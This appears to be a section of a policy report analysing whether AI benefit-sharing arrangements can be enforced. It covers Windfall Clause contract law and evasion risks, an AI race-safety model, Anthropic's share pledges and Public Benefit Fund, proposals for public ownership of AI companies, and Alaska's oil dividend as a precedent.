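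The charity rule may not cover a version of the clause that sends equal payments to everyone alive, including rich people, because a trust that did this might not count as a charity. The report leaves that question open. It is safer to draft the clause as a real exchange, in which the distributor could agree, for example, to run particular programmes or publicise the company's gifts.

Promises are easier to enforce under Scots law because it does not require consideration. A person can bind himself by a unilateral promise that nobody has accepted. He must usually put a gratuitous promise in writing, unless he makes it in the course of business. He must also intend to be legally bound, so a vague announcement about sharing the benefits of AI would still be unenforceable. But a Scottish plant owner who wrote "I bind myself to build the town a clinic by 2030" could owe the clinic even if he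 received nothing in return.

In England, a company can get a similar result by signing a deed, a formal document that binds without consideration. Reliance alone does not give people a right to sue there, as it does in America. But English courts will award only money for breach of a purely gratuitous promise, even one made in a deed, and will not order anyone to carry it out. A careful drafter would therefore use a deed and also have the distributor give something in return.

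### Who could sue, and for how much

The distributor is the company's contractual partner, so it can sue. But this right is useless if the company chose the distributor's board and the board doesn't want to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues borrow a remedy from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne, who proposed that charities should give an outside "contract plaintiff" the right to monitor their managers and sue them. Manne was concerned with charities that misuse their money, but a windfall clause could give an outsider a similar right against a company that doesn't pay.

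The people meant to benefit might also be able to sue. American courts let outsiders enforce a contract if the parties intended to give them that right, but not if they would merely happen to gain. An English statute of 1999 gives a similar right to people the contract identifies by name or as members of a class. The contract would therefore have to refer to people, for example as "every living adult", rather than to a goal such as "humanity's long-term flourishing".

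The parties to a contract can normally change it by agreement. If the distributor agreed to cut the 20% rate to 2%, the company could pay the lower rate without breaking any promise to the distributor. Outsiders who have accepted or relied on their rights under the contract can sometimes block such a change, but the contract may allow it anyway. Drafters could require a court to approve any reduction. They could also make the distributor a charity, since its trustees would breach their duties if they gave away a valuable claim for nothing.

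How much a court would award depends on when the company breaks the contract. If the company has earned the profits and refuses to pay, the distributor needs only the company's accounts and a figure for world output to calculate what it is owed. A breach before the windfall is much harder to value. Suppose a company sells its most promising technology to get round the clause. Its own engineers think there was an 80% chance that the technology would have brought the distributor $500 billion, which puts the expected loss at about $400 billion. A judge who puts the chance at 1% would award $5 billion. English courts award nothing for a chance they consider merely speculative, and American courts require damages to be proved with reasonable certainty.

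A company may find it profitable to break the contract if it expects to pay little for doing so. *England & Wales & Windfalls* describes the lack of adequate remedies as the most serious obstacle to a clause under English law. An order to perform the contract would be better than damages, but courts often refuse to grant one when the promise is only to pay money. They also will not order performance if that would force the company to break a later contract with a buyer who acted in good faith.

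Drafters could try several partial fixes. The parties could agree to have a panel of experts value any loss, since courts rarely overturn such valuations. But the company would presumably want sceptics on the panel, and it would still know more about its own technology than the panel did. The contract could state that both sides consider a windfall a realistic possibility, to stop the company from denying this later, but an English court might strike that out as a penalty if it led to enormous damages. The company could also promise a unique class of shares instead of cash, because courts are more willing to order someone to hand over something money can't replace.

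### Moving the profits out of reach

The simplest way for a signatory to avoid paying is to earn its profits in another company. O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent company and add up the profits of all its subsidiaries, which works while they remain one group. But suppose the company in the 2060 example splits into two independent companies with the same shareholders, each earning $2.5 trillion. Neither company's profits reach 1% of world output, so each owes about $22.3 billion. Together they owe less than a tenth of the original $488 billion, though the shareholders are just as rich. To prevent this, the clause would need to bind any company that the signatory spins off and count all their profits together.

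A company bound by the clause could also try to avoid it by selling the technology to a company that isn't. The report argues that this would make no financial sense, because the sale price would count as profit under the clause. If the technology is worth $3 trillion and the clause would take two-thirds, shareholders gain nothing by selling for less than $3 trillion. But the argument assumes that the price reflects the technology's value. The buyer could pay in its own shares, which the seller could pass on to its shareholders. If outsiders did not yet believe in the technology, the recorded price might be far below the threshold, and the seller's shareholders could still keep much of the later profit through their stake in the buyer.

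A duty to act in good faith would prohibit some of these schemes. American law implies one into every contract, but English judges have been reluctant to do so and tend to read even written good-faith clauses narrowly. *England & Wales & Windfalls* therefore recommends stating the contract's purpose at the start and prohibiting specific evasions. One of its suggestions is to require the company to give a day's notice before transferring intellectual property in exchange for shares, so that the distributor has time to ask a court to stop the transfer. The parties could also choose another country's law to govern the contract.

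A company is less likely to escape the clause by paying its profits out early, because it may pay dividends only from what is left after its debts, and a sum due under a binding clause is a debt. It could more easily spend the money before it becomes profit, by giving its founders enormous salaries or building data centres it doesn't need. The report considers basing payments on the company's stock market value, which is harder to depress without angering shareholders, but then the company might owe money in a year when it made none.

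A company that relocates is still bound by its contract, and the distributor can sue in whichever courts the contract names. But collecting the money is difficult if the company's assets are in a country that will not cooperate. An arbitration clause would help, because more than 170 countries have joined a treaty on enforcing arbitrators' awards, though the clause would do little if the company's new home country passed a law forbidding the payment.

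A government could also divert the money by taxing it. O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively suggest that an appropriate tax should replace the company's payments, with an independent body deciding which taxes qualify so that a badly designed national tax doesn't displace a working global clause. If the body approved the wrong tax, the nurse in Manila could lose her share to American taxpayers even though the company had kept its promise.

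The hardest case is a company that courts can't control. By definition, a company that owes large sums under the clause is among the most powerful organisations in the world. It could outspend any opponent, and it might bribe or threaten judges and legislators. The Windfall Clause report suggests making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, giving the distributor a stake in the company, and letting the distributor use any AI that would help the company in court. These measures might make a lawsuit fairer, but they all assume the company would obey the judgment.

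### Would a clause slow the race?

The clause might also reduce the danger itself. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds it to a model of an AI race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016. In the model, each company chooses how safely to work, but safety slows it down, and the fastest company wins. The winner's level of safety is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing.

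The more the companies mind losing, the more recklessly they race. Suppose each regards a rival's victory as half as bad as a disaster, so that winning is worth 1, losing safely 0.5 and a disaster 0. When the companies know one another's abilities, the winner's safety level equals its lead in ability divided by how much it minds losing (here 0.5), up to a maximum of 1. A winner with a lead of 0.2 would choose a safety level of 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster.

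Now suppose that the winner must give half of the prize to good causes, and that every company regards such a donation as only 20% as bad as a disaster. Winning is now worth 0.9 and losing safely 0.65. The companies have less reason to cut corners, so the winner's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72. The winner's expected payoff also rises, from 0.4 to about 0.65, because the much higher chance of avoiding a disaster outweighs the somewhat smaller prize.

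Bova and colleagues found this pattern across a wide range of assumptions. In their standard case of two companies, their formula gives an average disaster risk of about 23% without a clause. If the companies pledged the entire prize, the risk would fall to zero, and they would still gain by signing if they considered the donations at most about 40% as bad as a disaster. Companies would gain more from a clause when the race was more dangerous.

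These results depend on the strong assumptions that there is a single winner, that a disaster ruins every company equally, and that nobody can earn a windfall without risking disaster. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so one company could block it. Signing together could also cause legal trouble. *England & Wales & Windfalls* calls it unlikely but possible that British regulators would treat a well-publicised, industry-wide clause as an agreement to restrict competition. That would make the contracts void, and a company facing a windfall payment might prefer a fine.

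The model also assumes that the winner pays. Bova and colleagues call the clause credible because companies would rarely want to leave it during the race, once they learned who was ahead. But a leader far enough ahead to take full safety precautions anyway would usually do better without a clause. After a safe victory, the winner in the example above keeps a prize worth 1 if it doesn't pay and 0.9 if it does. The model gives companies a reason to sign the clause and stay in it during the race, but relies on courts to enforce payment afterwards.

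Another objection is that the clause could make racing worse if chief executives controlled the donations. A hired chief executive normally owns a small part of the company and must answer to its board for large spending. If she could direct half of an enormous profit to causes of her choice, winning would give her far more influence than it otherwise would. Her rivals might hate those causes, and owning shares in the winner through their pension funds would console them less.

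The same model shows how this could happen, although in its original form winners and losers view the donations in the same way. Suppose each company values its own causes as highly as keeping the money, but regards its rival's causes as 80% as bad as a disaster. If the winner gives away half, winning is still worth 1, but the value of losing safely falls from 0.5 to 0.35. With the same lead of 0.2, the winner's safety drops from 0.4 to about 0.31.

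The obvious fix is to have every company name the same recipient in advance. The funding each cause receives would then depend much less on which company wins. The 2020 proposal already sends the money to a separate distributor, but it also suggests letting companies influence the spending to encourage them to sign. That influence would bring back some of the problem.

### What a signed clause would secure

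There is no well-known case of an AI company signing a Windfall Clause. OpenAI's abandoned profit cap had a similar purpose, but it assigned the excess to the company's own nonprofit, not to an independent distributor.

If a company did sign, the people exposed to the risk would gain very different rights depending on who received the money. O'Keefe and colleagues outline three possible recipients. A Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would employ experts to find the projects that do the most good. An AI for Good Fund would pay teams to apply AI to problems such as disease and poverty. A Windfall Trust would hold the money for all living people, or perhaps all adults, as equal beneficiaries.

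The two funds might achieve more per dollar, but neither would owe anything to the nurse in Manila. She could benefit from a grant to a local hospital, or the experts could decide that people elsewhere needed the money more. Under the trust, she would have a share and could hold the trustees to their legal duties. Somebody would still have to keep track of eight billion beneficiaries, and the report doesn't explain how. It also suggests that the trust might offer the company a "lucrative buyout", which would return some of the money to the company's shareholders. Beneficiaries would need a way to stop the trustees from overpaying the company.

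A carefully drafted clause with an independent trust would create a secured entitlement in the sense used here, since the company could not withdraw at will and the trustees would have to enforce it. But the entitlement would be to a share of profits that may never exist, and if they do, the company may by then be very hard to sue. The entitlement would be strongest if the profits grew slowly in a country with working courts, and weakest if one company suddenly became far more powerful than everyone else.

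## Share funds, founders' pledges and public dividends

A Windfall Clause pays almost nothing until a company earns profits on a scale that hardly any company has reached, but shares already have a price and gain value as the company grows. In 2026 Anthropic set some of its shares aside for the public good, while OpenAI and Senator Bernie Sanders each proposed ways for the American public to own part of the AI industry. An older scheme for comparison is Alaska's, which has paid residents a yearly dividend from the state's oil wealth since 1982.

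Suppose the plant's owner announces at the town meeting that 5% of the plant's shares are "for the town". A resident who wants to know what this means for her should ask him five questions:

1. Who owns the shares now?
2. Who can take them back?
3. Who chooses the people or causes that will benefit?
4. Who can sue if the money never comes?
5. What can a resident claim for herself?

A founder may pledge to share his company's gains with the public but keep the shares, the power to cancel the pledge and the choice of who gets paid. If nobody can enforce the pledge and nothing happens to him if he breaks it, he has only told the public about his plans for his own property.

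### The founders' 80%

Anthropic has three arrangements for giving away shares, and some would be much easier to call off than others. The largest is the pledge by its seven founders to give away 80% of their stakes. Together they hold about 1.69 billion shares, so the pledge was worth about $112 billion at November's offering price of $83. It is also the easiest to withdraw, because the founders still own the shares and the prospectus describes the pledges as revocable.

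The founders also choose who benefits. Sataua (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that they could give through charities, private foundations or donor-advised funds. The US Treasury Secretary said at least one of them will donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. That may be a good cause, but it does not help children in other countries.

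The closest precedent is probably the Giving Pledge. About 36% of the American signers who have died had kept their pledge. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, says few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", according to an Associated Press report republished by KSL. He also thinks the sense of peril around AI should make AI donors act more urgently than earlier donors did.

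Anthropic's voting rules give its founders one less reason to delay giving away their stock. Founders of other companies often lose votes when they do so. Anthropic's founders vote through a jointly owned company, Founder LLC, which holds 50.1% of the votes and so controls most shareholder matters. Sataua reports that a founder remains a member by keeping 2% of the shares held at the public offering. A founder could therefore give away 98% of those shares and still have an equal say in how Founder LLC votes.

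The same rule lets the founders give away nearly all their wealth without giving up any power over the company that creates the risk. In its filing, Anthropic defends their control by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It also warns investors that the structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests. People exposed to the risk might welcome that, since founders who can't be outvoted could delay a dangerous model at the shareholders' expense, though nothing in the structure obliges them to do so.

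### Shares that employees give away

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a programme for donating their shares. The company adds three shares for each one given by longer-serving employees and one for each given by newer employees. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges that employees made before 30 September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays a TechCrunch report. TechCrunch estimated the value of the employees' pledges at $23 billion and the company's match at $53 billion, based on a price of about $95 a share. The final amounts depend on whether employees carry out their pledges, and many cannot donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

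If an engineer who qualifies for the higher match gives 1,000 shares to a health charity, Anthropic should add 3,000 more under a written plan that it filed with its prospectus. If it refused, she would probably have a legal claim, depending on the plan's terms, and the charity might have one too. Once the charity has the shares, neither she nor Anthropic can take them back. If she gives to a donor-advised fund instead, the charity that runs the fund owns the shares, and she can only advise it on how to use them.

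A completed employee donation is therefore the most secure of Anthropic's three arrangements, even though it starts as an individual's pledge. But only the charities that employees choose get that security. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that many employees will choose AI safety research and organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good.

Money for safety research could help everyone exposed to the risk by making a disaster less likely, without anyone having to pay them directly. But it is an odd form of compensation. If the plant's engineers paid for a better safety valve, the residents would be safer but would still get nothing in return for the remaining danger.

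### What the company's own fund holds

The Public Benefit Fund received 846.8 million shares, 5% of the total at the end of June 2026. Anthropic then issued many more shares, which reduced the fund's stake to roughly 4.7% by the time of the public offering. thezvi notes that the fund holds Class N shares, which have no vote on ordinary matters until someone else buys them.

Anthropic owns the whole fund, so in effect it owns shares in itself. Suppose investors hold 95 of a company's 100 shares and the company's subsidiary holds the other 5. The investors own the company, which owns the subsidiary, so the investors together still own everything. They give up 5% only when the subsidiary gives its shares away, or sells them and gives away the money. Until then, Anthropic has only announced the gift, and if it cancelled the gift, the value would stay with its shareholders.

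Anthropic's board can let the public benefit fund grow with the company, but it has not bound itself to do so. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes a structure that "increases the stake as the company grows", which sounds automatic, but the next sentence says that the extra 2% for every 50% rise in value comes "at the board's discretion". Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* calls the additions "discretionary, not automatic".

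If TechCrunch is right that the baseline is the $83 offering price, the first decision will come at $124.50 a share. At that price the company would be worth about $2.25 trillion, so adding 2% would mean giving up about $45 billion of stock. The temptation to refuse would increase with each step, as with any pledge that grows with a windfall.

The rule is also ambiguous. When Anthropic announced the fund, it had not explained how it would calculate the steps or whether it would limit the fund's stake. Suppose the company's value rises tenfold and the board approves every addition. If each step is 50% above the previous one, the fund would receive five additions and hold 15%. If each step is another 50% of the original value, it would receive eighteen additions and hold 41%. (Both figures ignore dilution by other new shares.) The difference would be worth almost $4 trillion, so the company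 ought to settle the rule now, while a generous one would still cost it little.

Accounts of shareholder approval for the fund conflict. Anthropic announced the 5% "subject to stockholder approval", and Boston 25 News' *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares* reported that shareholders would vote after the public offering. But Canelakes found that the company's filing already listed the shares as contributed. Both could be true if the contribution was conditional on a later vote. If that vote counts as a general shareholder matter, the founders' 50.1% is enough to decide it. Shareholders would be approving a gift at their own expense, and their approval would not give potential recipients a right to enforce it.

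Anthropic has not announced who will run the fund either. By default, the sole owner of an American limited liability company controls it, so Anthropic's board would have the final say unless Anthropic wrote a different arrangement into the fund's operating agreement. Anthropic promised more details in the coming months.

### Why Anthropic kept control, and what critics say

Anthropic says it chose a company it owns over a charity to allow "adjustability between different forms of giving". This is sensible because American charities can give money to people in need, but may have difficulty sending cheques to workers who have lost good jobs and still own a house. A fund that isn't a charity can pay both groups. It can also change its plans if AI affects work in unexpected ways.

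Such a fund could also spend money on politics, which American charities can do only within strict limits. Anthropic has said it will not use any of the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. This is one of the few definite restrictions on the fund, and anyone could check it if the company published the fund's accounts.

The need for flexibility explains why Anthropic avoided a charity, but not why it had to own the fund. It could have given the shares to an independent trust with equally broad purposes, whose trustees could have changed the form of giving but not returned the shares to the company. Anthropic may understandably want to see how AI develops before it parts with $74 billion, but people exposed to the risk can't postpone their exposure in the same way.

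Critics say AI companies are using donations to buy goodwill from a worried public, according to an Associated Press report in Boston 25 News. Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, which also assessed the Giving Pledge, went further, saying "their wealth belongs to the public in the first place". If she is right, the fund is a partial repayment and cannot also serve as compensation for danger. In May, before Anthropic announced the fund, its president, Daniela Amodei, told The Associated Press that the company's legal form helps investors, employees and outsiders to understand its intentions and "hold us accountable to them". Outsiders can criticise the company, but they can't sue it over how it balances profit and the public interest.

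Elon Musk, whose xAI competes with Anthropic, recommended "giving the shares directly to the public", according to The Straits Times. This would give recipients much more security, because Anthropic could not take the shares back and each owner could sell them, keep them or give them away. If the fund's shares were divided among 340 million Americans, each would get about two and a half, worth roughly $218 at the price on 23 November. If they were divided among everyone alive, each person would get about a tenth of a share, and the cost of finding eight billion people and opening accounts for them might use up much of the money.

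### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

Anthropic says it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust because the company's legal form allows directors to consider the public interest but does not make them directly accountable to the people they affect. The Trust might therefore seem to represent the public inside the company.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) sets out the original plan, under which the trust would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that it now elects four of seven. Anthropic has therefore kept a promise to hand over real power, which is evidence in its favour.

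The trust can influence the fund only through those directors. Since the board decides whether to add shares, the trust could replace directors who kept refusing to add any, or choose ones who would oppose taking the existing shares back. But Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the trust does not manage the company's daily operations and that its special share carries no claim to money. Nothing announced so far lets the trust choose the fund's recipients or veto a decision to close the fund.

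Even the trust's majority on the board has limits. One of its four seats needs an additional approval, and if that seat were empty, the trust would have three directors, the same number as those elected by the general vote, which the founders control. thezvi also reports that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees receive special voting shares for such decisions, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. This is a fairly sensible way to distribute votes, because people who have promised away their shares have less reason to put profit first, but it keeps the decision among insiders.

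The trustees choose their own successors, for renewable one-year terms, and no court or voter outside the company can replace them for neglecting people exposed to the risk. As of 2023, the company and some groups of long-standing shareholders could enforce the trust's agreement. thezvi thinks the trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The trust would be much more useful to people exposed to the risk if it owned the fund's shares and had a legal duty to distribute them.

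### Three plans for public ownership

A legislature can create the kind of claim that a company has declined to create. In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give Americans a stake in the growth AI brings. That summer it reportedly discussed a 5% stake for the US government. Sanders's bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on AI companies, payable in stock. By December 2026, none of the three had become law or produced a payment. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it.

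OpenAI's paper is a policy proposal, so OpenAI would owe the public nothing if Congress ignored it. A 5% stake is different because the company's owners could agree to hand it over. But the stake would belong to the government rather than to individual citizens. The Treasury could use the income to reduce the deficit or fund the military, and a resident who expected a cheque would have no legal claim to one.

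A 5% stake in a company worth $1.5 trillion, about what Anthropic was worth at its offering, would be worth $75 billion, or about $220 for each American. A 50% stake would be worth $750 billion, or about $2,200 each. If a fund kept the shares and paid out 4% of their value every year, each American would receive about $9 a year from the smaller stake and $88 from the larger one. Stakes in several such companies would add up to a useful sum, but not enough to live on unless the companies grew enormously.

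A tax paid in stock has a great advantage over a pledge because the companies would hand over the shares now, before a windfall made them rich enough to resist, and their boards could not change their minds later. Shareholders would reasonably object that they had bought their shares under different rules, and they would probably challenge the tax in court. Investors might also put less money into American AI companies if they feared that a tax presented as one-time would be repeated. Lower investment would reduce the value of the shares the public had just received, though people who think the industry is moving too fast might not mind the slowdown.

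Public ownership could also weaken public regulation. A government that owned half of an AI company would profit when the company released a powerful model early, and so would every voter who received a dividend. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI faces a similar conflict of interest. Congress could reduce the government's conflict by giving the shares to a fund that had no influence over regulators, or by requiring the fund to sell them gradually and invest the proceeds across the whole economy.

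### What happened to Alaska's dividend

Alaska is the best-known test of what a legislated dividend guarantees. In 1969 the state raised $900 million by selling oil leases at Prudhoe Bay. It soon spent the money, and many Alaskans thought the state had wasted much of it. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and similar income into a Permanent Fund. The amendment lets the state use the fund's principal only for investments that earn income. The fund now holds more than $80 billion.

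The legislature created the dividend later, by ordinary law, and the state paid the first one, of $1,000, in 1982. The law set a formula based on the fund's earnings over five years, and the state followed it for more than three decades. Politicians had good reason to leave the dividend alone. In a 1999 advisory vote, about five in six voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on state government.

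After the oil price collapsed in 2014, Alaska faced a deficit of billions of dollars. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and each resident received $1,022 instead of a little over $2,000. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former senators sued. They argued that the law required the fund's managers to transfer the money automatically, so there was no appropriation for the governor to veto.

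In *Wielechowski v. State* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiffs. The state constitution generally forbids the legislature to dedicate revenue to a particular purpose, and it requires an appropriation before the state spends money. The court held that the 1976 amendment made an exception for money paid into the fund but not for the income paid out. The dividend therefore has to compete with schools, roads and other spending in each year's budget, whatever amount the statutory formula would produce.

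Mike Dunleavy won Alaska's governorship in 2018 after promising full dividends and repayment of what residents had lost to earlier cuts, but the legislature did not fund the repayments. The dividend has varied widely since then. It was $3,284 in 2022, including a payment to help with energy costs, and $1,000 in 2025.

Alaska has still paid some dividend every year since 1982, a better record than most of the voluntary pledges described earlier. The fund also survived a budget crisis in which the state badly needed the money. The constitution protected the fund but not the dividend, so residents who thought the dividend was equally safe were mistaken.

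### An AI dividend on Alaska's model

An AI fund built the same way could become very large while paying people very little. If a law protected only the shares, a future legislature could keep every share and spend all the income on something else. People exposed to the risk would need separate protection for the payments.

Congress could avoid Alaska's exact problem by passing a standing appropriation, which would let payments continue without a new vote each year, as Social Security pensions do. But Congress could still amend or repeal that appropriation. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the US Supreme Court held that paying into Social Security did not give workers a property right that would prevent Congress from changing their future benefits. An American could probably sue if officials refused to pay a dividend that current law granted her, but she could not sue Congress for abolishing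 it.

A dividend set by statute is a weaker claim than the escrow account in the earlier example, since Congress can change what it owes. It is considerably stronger than a claim on Anthropic's fund, because Congress would have to repeal the dividend openly, after a debate, and then face the people who had lost it. A constitutional amendment would give more protection, but it needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states, so few supporters of a dividend would want to wait for one.

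Alaska also had an easier starting point because the state owned the oil land and could save its own royalties without taking anything from the companies' shareholders. The Permanent Fund spreads its money across many investments, so a bad year for one oil company hardly matters to residents. A fund that held only AI shares would fall with them, possibly when people had also lost their jobs because an AI boom had failed.

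### People outside the paying country

Alaska pays its dividend only to residents, who must normally have lived there for a full calendar year and intend to stay. It first planned to pay more to people who had lived there longer, but in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982) the US Supreme Court struck that plan down as unconstitutional because it discriminated against newcomers. No court would give the nurse in Manila similar protection if an American law left her out of a dividend.

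She would be in the majority, since about 96% of the world's people live outside the United States. If half of that $1.5 trillion company belonged to all of humanity and paid out 4% a year, each person would receive less than $4 a year. Paying only Americans would make the dividend more than twenty times as large, which is one reason politicians are likely to prefer it. American voters may also feel that an American industry owes its own country first. That could justify how Congress spends a tax, but it doesn't explain what a foreigner gets in return for the risk.

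Her own government could tax AI companies on what they sell in the Philippines. It has charged a 12% value-added tax on digital services from abroad since 2025. But Filipino customers probably bear much of that tax, and it would bring in little from a company that made its money elsewhere. A treaty could give every country a share in a common fund, but no such treaty exists, and the countries with the most valuable AI companies would have the most to lose by signing one.

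A private fund has the advantage that it can pay people in any country. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has spent months preparing for larger donations, and KSL reports that it raised money this year to supply many more phones to people who don't have one. Anthropic could therefore pay people in poor countries long before Congress is likely to. A private fund is the arrangement most likely to include the nurse, but its owner can cancel it.

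The table lists the answers to the five questions for each arrangement. The answers for the three American plans assume that the plans take effect roughly as described above.

| Arrangement | Who owns the asset? | Who can revoke the gift? | Who chooses the recipients? | Who can sue? | What can the exposed claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | The founders | Each founder | Each founder | Probably nobody | Nothing |
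| Employee pledges and match | Employees and Anthropic, then a charity | Perhaps the employee before the transfer; nobody afterwards | Employees | Probably employees, and perhaps the charities, over the match | Nothing |
| Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic, through its LLC | Anthropic | Anthropic, unless it delegates the choice | At most, shareholders | Nothing |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund (proposed) | A public fund | Congress | Congress | Depends on the law | Perhaps a payment, for Americans |
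| 5% government stake (reportedly discussed) | The US government | Congress, by selling it or redirecting the income | Congress | The government, if the company breaks the deal | Nothing directly |
| Sanders's stock tax (proposed) | The US government or a public fund | Congress | Congress | The government, to collect the tax | Depends on the law; probably nothing for foreigners |
| Alaska's dividend (paid since 1982) | The state | The legislature or governor, each year; only voters can release the principal | The legislature, through residence rules | Residents, over a dividend the state has funded | That year's dividend, for residents only |
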